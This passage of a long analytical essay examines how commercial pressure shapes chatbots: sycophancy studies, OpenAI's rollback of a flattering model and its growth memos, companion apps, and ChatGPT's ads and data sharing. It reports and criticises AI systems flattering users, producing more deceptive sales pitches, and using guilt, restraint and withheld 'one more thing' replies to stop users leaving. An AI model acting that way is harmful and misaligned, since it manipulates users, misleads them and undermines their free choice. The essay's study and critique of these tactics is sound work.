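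The paper's headline figures for sales and elections need even more care, because they combine results from different models or training methods. For example, the 6.3% gain in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing both come from Llama, but from two different training methods. With the method that produced the 14.0% rise, the model won 55.9% of contests, and the share of misleading pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra sales, so the falsehoods did not always win people over.

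Still, harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons for each training method, although nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. Real people who were shown pairs of pitches chose the one from the trained version of Llama 56% of the time, so the simulated buyers were a reasonable guide to human taste. The study is decent evidence that competing for approval tends to make texts less truthful, but poor evidence that the effect is large.

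### How much flattery do people want?

The 2026 studies of real users suggest that people don't always prefer more flattery. If they did, a company that followed their preferences would repeatedly end up with a chatbot like HH.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. Those it endorsed rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again.

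Ordinary chatbots behave rather like the endorsing one. The researchers gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writers to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces are unlikely to fix this, because the endorsement that causes harm also brings people back.

But the experiments compared only endorsement and disapproval. They show that people prefer to hear that they were right, but not whether people want more flattery than chatbots already give them. The researchers also measured whether people intended to return, which is weaker evidence than whether they did.

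The best counter-evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), a study in which 1,500 people made decisions about things like investments, donations and forecasts. Some had no chatbot, some had an ordinary one, and some had one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were somewhat less willing to use it again.

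Even the ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for what people were already inclined to do than against it. It still brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, apparently because they took in the useful information and discounted the flattery. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected it to push them further apart. This doesn't refute the *Science* experiments, though, because deciding how to invest is very different from deciding whether to apologise to your sister.

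In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had people discuss policy or get feedback on their emails with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. These were the default, one version instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two instructed to flatter. In a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the accuracy version was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the most sycophantic version. But people found the accuracy version less respectful and less satisfying than the default, and they rated the flattering versions no higher than the default.

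Approval therefore seems to rise as a chatbot moves from candour to today's default, then level off or fall as it becomes more sycophantic. If so, commercial pressure would keep sycophancy about where it is rather than push it ever higher. This would also explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend when they sent their opening questions to 102 other models. However, a company that made its chatbot more candid would probably see its ratings fall.

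HH doesn't fit this picture neatly. Many people found it ridiculously flattering, yet it won its A/B tests. Perhaps the people who complained online were a minority and most users were happy with it. Or perhaps people enjoyed it for a few days and would have tired of it. OpenAI withdrew the model before anyone could test either explanation.

Telling people about sycophancy seems to protect them only partly. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. A simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) was more encouraging. Its simulated users, who weighed evidence perfectly, were much less likely to develop a false belief if they knew that a chatbot might be flattering them, though some still did.

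### From the new launch rule to the Code Orange

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. The rule covers hallucination (made-up information), deception, reliability and personality. It applies even if A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement, as in April. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy and might let volunteers try some models before release.

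The company had strong reasons to be careful. By November 2025 the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Nobody can say how many of these crises were connected to users' ratings, and flattery was not the only problem.

OpenAI also had evidence that heavy use did not indicate benefit. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use chatbots more, but even then a company would have been wrong to count their visits as success.

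GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems. Many users thought it was cold. OpenAI had also cut off access to GPT-4o without warning, and Platformer described a huge backlash. GPT-5 is the best evidence that OpenAI will release a model that some people like less. But the model was also faster and better at coding and writing, so OpenAI still stood to gain from releasing it.

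About two months later, in October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, according to four employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Meanwhile, Altman had announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, with a choice of personalities and, for adults, erotic conversations.

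The memo described a less validating model as the problem and set a deadline for increasing users by 5%. Nothing in the reporting suggests that it called for more flattery, and faster answers or a better search feature could also bring in those users, but the quickest response to that diagnosis and deadline is to make the model more pleasing. Google's search executives had worried about the same thing in 2019, when they refused to promise a precise number of users.

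OpenAI replied to the Times that it aims for "healthy engagement" and wants to help users reach their goals. That may be sincere, but a count of daily users doesn't show whether their engagement is healthy, so the company would need a second measure to find out.

### Whether return rates still decide

In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google released a strong new model. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) of The Wall Street Journal described him as putting ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of more ambitious research. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, relays the newspaper's reporting that Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals" and thought OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard on which people choose the better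 of two models' answers.

Tangermann takes this to mean that OpenAI would accept a more sycophantic model in return for engagement. Altman's words don't establish that, since a thumbs-down for a wrong answer is a user signal too. But seven months earlier, OpenAI had named such signals as a likely cause of its worst update, and now it wanted to make more use of them. The leaderboard has the same weakness as the A/B tests, because it also rewards whichever answer people prefer.

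Names like "code red" are less alarming than they sound. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company declares such codes whenever it wants staff to concentrate on one thing. Its user and sales targets matter more, and they continued. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed that ChatGPT had missed its goal of 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was still struggling with cancelled subscriptions. Palazzolo and Woo's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* (2026) reported that it was only approaching that figure in late July 2026.

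OpenAI still set itself targets for users after the April update, and it has said that it watches whether they return. This doesn't establish that it still decides which model to release based on return rates. The details about HH came out because employees talked to reporters, and there is no comparable account of a launch in 2026.

The launch-blocking rule is so far untested. It faces plenty of commercial pressure, but outsiders can examine only the models that OpenAI releases. When Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions, it agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one set of opinion questions. ChatGPT adds its own instructions and may behave differently, and no rule would remove sycophancy entirely. The clearest sign that the rule works would be a documented case in which OpenAI refused to launch a model because of its behavior, even though the model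 had won its A/B tests.

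## Memory, voice and personas used to bring people back

A company can get users to come back more often without retraining its model by repurposing features it added for other reasons, such as memory, voice and personas. Most of these features also help users in some way, so a benefit to users doesn't show that a feature has kept its original purpose. Better evidence comes from what the company told its staff and which results it used to judge the feature.

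### Memory and voice

ChatGPT's memory spares users from repeating themselves. It also discourages them from switching to a rival, even if nobody intended it to, because they would have to start again with an assistant that knows nothing about them.

There is little evidence that OpenAI tuned memory to bring people back. People returned more often to the HH version, which used memory differently, but it also had other changes, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effects from that of memory. OpenAI's use of memories to select ads is a much clearer example of memory being given a second purpose.

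The evidence on voice is better. In a May 2024 livestream, OpenAI demonstrated advanced voice mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT in real time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the voice sighed, paused for breath and became so flirtatious that OpenAI cut the sound. Some outside testers told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended. The feature prompted OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affects people's emotional well-being, which it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

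*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment in which people were randomly assigned to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Because the assignment was random, the type of chatbot probably caused the difference. But speaking may take longer than typing, so the fairer comparison is between the two voices, which differed by only 36 seconds a day.

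The researchers made the voice more engaging by rewriting the model's standing instructions, so a company could do the same in an afternoon. The experiment does not show that OpenAI has done this to increase use.

### Personalities and closing questions

OpenAI let users choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", after many complained that GPT-5 was cold. With later models they can also adjust its warmth and enthusiasm, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. The company was giving users something they had asked for, but it was also worried about growth, as its Code Orange showed, and the reporting doesn't establish how much each motive influenced the changes.

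Letting users choose a personality is better than giving everyone the same one, because people who want blunt answers can get them. But this choice does not protect someone who picks the most agreeable setting during a bad month, and people who never open the menu still get the default.

Closing questions are harder to judge. An assistant that plans a trip and then asks whether the user wants a packing list may save them some trouble, but it also invites another message. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that targeted follow-up questions lead people to engage and disclose more, while longer conversations are not necessarily better.

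A company can end up using these questions for retention without deciding to. If it selects training examples by predicting whether users will continue the conversation, as Meta did for its AI characters, replies that end with an easy question will tend to score well, whether or not the question was worth asking.

### Messages the assistant sends first

Meta's work on chatbots that message users unprompted has the clearest link to retention, because the guidelines for training them mention it explicitly. Business Insider obtained the guidelines from Alignerr, a data-labelling firm that was helping Meta train the customisable chatbots in its AI Studio. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* quotes them as promising that the work, called Project Omni, would "provide value for users" and improve "re-engagement and user retention". In one example,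 a film chatbot asks whether the user has discovered any new soundtracks and offers to recommend something for the next movie night.

Retention was therefore part of this feature's purpose from the start, but the use of past conversations drifted. The Decoder reports that the chatbots could refer to those conversations in their messages, so something a user typed to get a film recommendation later becomes a reason to contact that user.

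According to heise's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*, Meta told TechCrunch that a chatbot would follow up only within 14 days of a conversation and only if the user had sent at least five messages. If the user ignored the follow-up, the chatbot would not send another. These are sensible rules against pestering, but they do not require that the user want a message or that the message be useful.

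Unprompted messages may not work especially well. In companion logs analysed in *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), users answered 22.4% of 428 such messages within an hour, compared with 72.6% of the companion's ordinary replies. The comparison is a little unfair, since someone who receives an ordinary reply is already in the conversation. Using memory didn't seem to help, as users answered only 22 of the 123 messages triggered by a stored memory. But for a company with hundreds of millions of users, an answer from one person in five would still mean many extra conversations.

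There is also a good case for assistants that act first. Siegler (2026), in *The AI Assistant Wars*, argues that they help people who don't know what to ask for, but that people will keep using them only if they are useful, for example by saving them money. An assistant that acts first could tell a user about a forgotten subscription, which a purely reactive chatbot could not do.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

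Companion apps offer friendship or romance with an AI character. Emotional attachment is part of what they sell, so a clingy reply is not necessarily drift. Studying these apps still shows which retention tactics work and which ones users notice.

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those in two newer datasets. People were more likely to say goodbye after longer conversations, so a farewell gives an app a clear signal that an engaged user is about to leave.

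The researchers then tested how six popular companion apps respond to goodbyes, using 200 conversations with each app. In each conversation, GPT-4o wrote the user's side of four short exchanges, and the researchers then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but no actual users took part.

Across five of the apps, 37.4% of responses used emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used it, and including Flourish lowers the overall rate to about 31%.

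To test whether the tactics worked, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they were to stop using such an app.

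| Tactic | Reply used in the experiments | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent after goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Guilt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
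| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |

The apps also ignored the goodbye in 3% of manipulative replies, a tactic the experiments did not include. The shares total more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

In the most effective reply, the AI promised one more thing and withheld it. People who received this reply stayed for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 after a neutral farewell. In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, it made them more curious than a neutral farewell did, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more. It worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so its effect does not depend on a long relationship.

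Replies that used guilt or tried to hold users back made people much more inclined to quit, but replies that promised one more thing did not. A company that tracked both extra messages and cancellations would therefore tend to drop the guilt and restraint and keep the promises. This is what revenue pressure should produce, since users can hardly see the harm in the tactic that remains.

The experiments are weaker evidence about return visits. The participants were paid and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and nobody measured whether they came back the next day. Many of the extra messages came from people who were still trying to leave. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75% of people repeated that they were going, and 43% were polite about it.

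De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether developers wrote this behaviour into the apps or training produced it. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so some of the clinginess may come from them. Revenue doesn't neatly explain the differences between apps either, because Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate of the five. But Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation and was the only app with no premium add-ons to sell, shows that a companion can let users leave without pressing them to stay.

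### Why heavy use and loneliness go together

OpenAI's work with MIT is the best evidence on whether heavy use of a general assistant harms people, but it does not settle the question. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that OpenAI ran in November 2024 through a pop-up shown to users of advanced voice mode. Of the 4,076 people who responded, 1,743 were among the heaviest users and the rest were selected at random. The heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

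OpenAI ran software over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs of emotional involvement, such as pet names or requests for comfort. Most heavy users showed almost none, but for a small number, the signs appeared in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* warns that platform-wide averages may hide effects on such a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, which would still have been about 1.2 million people.

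The month-long trial recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and received $100. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or a voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Those who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and reported more emotional dependence and more compulsive use.

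But the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot. Heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may use a chatbot more, or something else, such as a break-up, could cause both. The researchers adjusted for people's loneliness at the start, which helps but cannot account for a break-up in the second week. They first measured dependence after a week of use, so they had no true baseline for it.

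The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants became slightly less lonely on average, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this. To learn whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to randomly assign different amounts of use, for example by giving half the participants a daily limit.

Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. But voice itself led people to spend more time, so groups matched on time are no longer random. Someone who typed for six minutes a day may have been an unusually keen user, while six minutes was typical for someone who talked.

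### Adult conversations, from Replika to 2026

OpenAI encountered the commercial appeal of emotional attachment to AI before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 its models powered Replika, an app where users could create AI friends. Many users fell in love with them, and sexual conversations were common. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote online that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts.

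Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's models answered questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that some answers were dangerous. Krueger and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the models, while some colleagues replied that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later told The New York Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

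In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. He said OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health risks and wanted to "treat adult users like adults". When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

A company that wants people to use its chatbot more has an obvious reason to favor romance. In the chat logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message from either side expressing romantic interest as after other messages. This too is only a correlation, and people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic.

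OpenAI planned to launch ChatGPT's adult mode in December 2025, postponed it to early 2026, and shelved it indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, gives several reasons. Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that engineers struggled to filter out. Some employees doubted the project fit OpenAI's mission, and some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

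OpenAI's well-being advisers had unanimously opposed the plan for Adult Mode, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. OpenAI's age-estimation software also mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that error rate could have given 12 million of them access.

In August 2026, OpenAI began moving every user it identified as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). In September, the restrictions on erotic content still applied to adults, and the adult mode had no launch date (Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026).

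The restriction survived, but it is a weak example of a boundary that held, because the investors who stood to profit from erotic conversations expected to make little from them. Their objections show that commercial pressure can work against drift when a new use threatens a company's reputation or its sales to businesses.

### The case for keeping a companion

The rules on erotic content did not stop people from becoming attached to ChatGPT through ordinary conversation. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users felt they had lost a friend. Within days Altman agreed to keep GPT-4o for paying customers. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune put that at about 100,000 people.

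Some GPT-4o users pleaded with Altman, and thousands of messages about the model arrived while he was recording a podcast. Others tried to build their own versions. One user wrote that any model can say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Fortune that socially isolated or neurodivergent users could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that losing one could cause real grief. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier finding that AI companions can reduce loneliness.

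These users have a reasonable complaint. They found something that helped them, and OpenAI took it away, partly because similar conversations had harmed other people. If OpenAI makes its models less warm for everyone to protect a small number of users, the people with the fewest alternatives may lose the most.

But users' attachment also makes drift harder to reverse. The August protest delayed the retirement of a model that OpenAI knew had been too flattering. The company retired it only when few people still used it, so the retirement is weak evidence that OpenAI would withdraw a popular model.

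The objection to paternalism is a serious argument against banning companion chatbots, but it doesn't justify manipulating users when they try to leave. Adults are entitled to stop talking to a chatbot whenever they want, and guilting them into staying doesn't respect that choice.

### Telling a reminder from a retention device

A helpful reminder is useful even if the user reads it and never opens the app. So one test for any message an assistant sends is whether the company would still want to send it if it contained all the useful information and nobody replied.

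One test of an unprompted message is whether it is useful to a user who doesn't reply or open the app. "Your passport expires in March" passes, and so does a message that names a forgotten subscription and its price, even though nobody requested it. Meta's sample message about soundtracks fails because it tells the user nothing and only has a point if they answer. "I found a way to save you money" also fails if the details are available only in the app. The same test works for closing questions. An offer to make a packing list is fine if the travel plan is already complete, but not if the assistant held back half of the plan so that the user would have to ask.

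*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in AI, classes cliffhangers, attempts to make users feel guilty for being away and requests to report back as "engagement hooks". It also includes phrases such as "I'm always here for you", which seems strict, since the same words could comfort someone in distress. It makes an exception for users who have explicitly asked for a companion.

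The simple test needs that exception too. If someone asks for a chat every evening, the conversation itself is the benefit, and a message inviting them to talk is what they wanted. The remaining questions are whether they can easily cancel the arrangement and whether the chatbot lets them leave when they say goodbye.

A company could check its own motives with an A/B test that sends half of users the complete message and the other half a teaser they have to open. The teaser would probably bring more people back, and a company that chose it for that reason would have turned its reminder into a way to retain users. Outsiders would not see the test, but they could read the message the company chose.

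## Conversations reused to choose advertisements

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and the first ones appeared in the United States on 9 February. By late October they were running in 89 countries. Comparing the new rules and announcements OpenAI published as the business grew shows how far it moved from its original plan.

Most of OpenAI's steps changed at least one of the five parameters that contextual integrity uses to describe a flow of information.

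| 2026 | What OpenAI did | What changed in the flow |
|---|---|---|
| January | Announced ads chosen from the current conversation | Recipient and transmission principle: OpenAI also receives users' words as a seller of ad space, and uses them to earn money |
| February | Added past chats and reactions to earlier ads | Type: stored conversations and clicks |
| April | Stopped blocking ads by default where people seek medical, legal or financial advice | Type: more delicate subjects |
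| By May | Let advertisers reach Americans who had not logged in | Subject: people using ChatGPT without logging in |
| June to August | Let advertisers upload customer lists and report purchases | Sender: businesses supply information about users |
| July and August | Set out which health, finance and legal advertisers it may accept | Nothing, but ads can match delicate subjects more closely |
| September | Tested sponsored chatbots that open from an ad | Recipient, if the business can read what people type |
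| October | Announced picture ads and expanded to 89 countries | Subject: users in more countries |

### From the current chat to stored ones

In January OpenAI set out five principles for ads in ChatGPT. The ads would help pay for wide access to AI and would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Advertisers would not see conversations, users would control how the company used their data, and long-term value would come before revenue. OpenAI planned to put the ads below answers on the Free and Go plans and to choose them "based on your current conversation". In its mock-up, a person who asks for Mexican dinner-party recipes sees an ad for hot sauce.

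OpenAI had described contextual advertising, but when the test began 24 days later, it was running personalised advertising. It chose ads by "the topic of your conversation, your past chats, and past interactions with ads", and the settings also had a switch for using memory.

OpenAI had already said in January that users could turn off personalisation and clear the data used for ads, which implies that it meant to personalise ads, so this was not quite a reversal. But when it explained how the test would work, it mentioned only the current conversation, and readers could easily have assumed that it would use nothing else to choose ads.

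OpenAI let people avoid the ads by paying for a Plus or Pro plan, or by accepting fewer messages a day on the Free plan. The lower limit hardly affects light users. It affects people much more if they rely on ChatGPT every day and can't afford a subscription, and OpenAI says the ads are for these people.

### From banned topics to sensitive conversations

In January and again in February, OpenAI wrote that during the test it would keep ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics", such as health, mental health and politics. It relaxed this rule in April. The changelog entry for that month in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) describes "a more precise approach", under which medical, legal and financial advice "are no longer categorically blocked from ads by default", although ads were still not allowed in sensitive conversations.

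The test was still running at the time. On 7 May, OpenAI announced plans to expand its "ads pilot" to more countries. The company had told users that health was off limits during the test, then opened part of that subject halfway through.

OpenAI could reply that in February it had also written that it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature", which warned people that the rules would loosen. It could also argue that an ordinary medical question is not a sensitive one. The second reply is weaker because the original rule covered "regulated" topics as well as sensitive ones, and medicine is regulated even when the question is ordinary.

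OpenAI also left the old rule in its February announcement after the rule lapsed in April. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* points out that OpenAI had updated the announcement three times by August without correcting the sentence about health.

OpenAI has good reasons to replace a blanket ban. Banning ads in every conversation near health would keep ads for running shoes from someone who wants to get fit, and doing the same for money would block an ad for a budgeting app. Few users would want either restriction. But an outsider can test a ban on a topic by asking about the topic and looking for an ad. A rule that depends on how OpenAI's software assesses a whole conversation is much harder to test.

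The 20 November version of the policy gives the most detail about that judgement. OpenAI considers whether a subject is central to the conversation and whether somebody has disclosed a sensitive personal situation, so a passing mention does not necessarily keep ads out. The company excludes conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and those about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. It also excludes conversations that show signs of vulnerability such as grief, loneliness, unstable housing, urgent legal trouble and serious financial hardship.

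The list is thoughtful and in one respect better than the January sentence, which did not mention loneliness or debt. The exclusion for emotional dependence is especially welcome, since emotionally dependent users may be the easiest to sell to.

In July OpenAI listed the health and finance categories in which it might approve ads in the United States, case by case. The current list includes health insurance, dental care, dietary supplements, medical tests, urgent-care clinics, credit cards, mortgages and personal loans. In August it began to allow ads from licensed American lawyers, including immigration and personal-injury lawyers. It still refuses ads for debt settlement, credit repair and diet pills, which tend to target people already in difficulty.

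The person in the earlier example has had burning chest pain after meals for three weeks. In January, an ad beside their conversation would plainly have broken OpenAI's rule. Now that depends on whether the software treats the pain as a sensitive health condition. If it doesn't, the ad probably won't be for antacids, which are not among the listed categories, but it could be for a supplement or an urgent-care clinic. OpenAI would earn money from either ad, though the clinic might be what this person needs and the supplement could delay a visit to the doctor.

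Loans raise the same difficulty. A lender may advertise personal loans, but not in a conversation about serious financial hardship. Somebody who asks how to combine three credit-card debts into one is a borderline case, and so are many of the people who would click on a loan ad.

### Advertisers send data to OpenAI

OpenAI's promise not to give conversations to advertisers covers information that leaves OpenAI, but in June OpenAI began to receive more information from advertisers.

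According to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026), OpenAI published terms around 17 June that let advertisers upload their own customer data to build "custom audiences", groups of people they want to reach. Twitter sold a similar service when it matched shops' customer lists with the phone numbers people had given it for security. The tool is common in online advertising and does not by itself show that OpenAI reuses contact details as Twitter did. But it does let a shop's records affect what a person sees in ChatGPT.

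OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), published on 18 August, lists further additions. The OpenAI Pixel is code that advertisers put on their websites to report what visitors do there, and the Conversions API lets them send such reports from their own computers. A "conversion" is whatever the advertiser wants to happen, usually a purchase, and OpenAI could now aim ads at conversions as well as views or clicks.

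One day earlier, automatic advanced matching had become the default on existing pixels, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI gains 2 Latin American markets for ChatGPT ads reaching 9 total*. Meta's ad system has a feature of the same name, which sends Meta scrambled versions of details such as email addresses so that it can work out which of its users visited a shop. OpenAI's version presumably does something similar. It would apply unless an advertiser changed the setting.

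OpenAI could therefore learn from a shop that a user who discussed mattresses with ChatGPT in the morning bought one in the afternoon. The user never told ChatGPT about the purchase, and the user's agreement with OpenAI is a poor guide to what they expect of the shop. Receiving this data from advertisers is compatible with never selling data to them.

The way OpenAI charges for ads helps explain why it wants this information. In April it began selling ads by the click. Battelle (2026), in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale*, pointed out that marketers could now compare ChatGPT directly with Google and Meta, and predicted that if its ads did worse, OpenAI would "have no choice but to modify its products". By the end of August, OpenAI reported that in most campaigns, advertisers paid for clicks or aimed for outcomes such as sales.

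This change gives a company less reason to prolong conversations and more reason to find out who is about to buy. A company paid by the view earns more when people stay longer and see more ads, but one paid by the click or the sale earns little from a long conversation in which nobody buys anything. It can identify likely buyers from past chats, customer lists and purchase reports. Battelle's prediction has so far come true for the advertising tools, but it is still only a prediction about the assistant.

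Advertisers can also learn something about users' conversations without OpenAI sharing any chats. Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* explains that advertisers write "context hints", short descriptions of when they want their ad to appear. If a dentist asks for conversations about replacing a missing tooth, the dentist can guess what anyone who clicks on the ad was talking about. OpenAI promised in February to prevent narrow targeting, and advertisers learn less from a click when the hint is broader.

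In September OpenAI went further and began testing Sponsored Agents, which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that people can talk to after clicking an ad. If the business can read the conversation, what the user says reaches a new recipient, though the user did choose to talk to the agent. The risk is that people used to confiding in ChatGPT will confide just as freely in a shop's chatbot that opens from the same screen.

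### The promises that stood and the one that disappeared

OpenAI still promises to label its ads and keep them separate from answers. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI gains 7 Asian markets for ChatGPT ads, passing 60 countries*, notes that the wording of this promise has barely changed since May. Labels can't show whether the ads alter the answers.

The position of the ads has changed more than the labels. In January, OpenAI planned to put them at the bottom of an answer. The picture format in its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) appears while ChatGPT is generating an image. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes this as bringing ads into the processing time between prompts. This placement appeals to advertisers because the user has nothing else to look at while waiting. It also gives OpenAI a use for a delay that it would otherwise want to shorten.

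OpenAI has also kept its ad-free plans. In its August and September announcements, it named only Plus, Pro and Enterprise as ad-free, whereas in February it had also named Business and Education. The omission is a reason to check again, but not evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. Rijo found nothing to suggest that Business and Education had lost their exemption, and Help Net Security still listed both at the end of August.

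The protection for minors is harder to assess. OpenAI promised not to show ads in accounts where the user said they were under 18 or the company predicted they were. At first it tested ads only on logged-in adults. By May, advertisers in the United States could also reach logged-out users, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. Logged-out users have not told OpenAI their age through an account, and the company probably has less history from which to predict it.

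OpenAI did drop one January promise from its later announcements. Under the heading "Long-term value", it had written, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and added that it put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. The February announcement kept the heading but replaced both sentences with a passage about how useful and relevant ads could be. Neither sentence appears in the long announcements of 18 and 31 August or in the November policy.

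In February OpenAI also listed what would "always remain true". The list covered independent answers, private conversations and users' control over their experience, but not time spent.

OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise, which is still in the January announcement. Later announcements say the company follows its ads principles but don't list them all, and it may have left this one out to save space. But it evidently thought the promises about labels and privacy were worth including, since it repeated them in country after country. A company can more easily abandon a promise it made only once, because fewer people will remember it.

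### How often the ads appear, and to whom

OpenAI could show many more ads without breaking any of these promises. SE Ranking, a company that sells software for tracking ads in ChatGPT, collected the answers to 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States on 23 July. The prompts covered 20 subject areas, and 12,974 prompts (25.94%) returned an ad. The rate was 28.69% in healthcare and 28.76% in news and politics.

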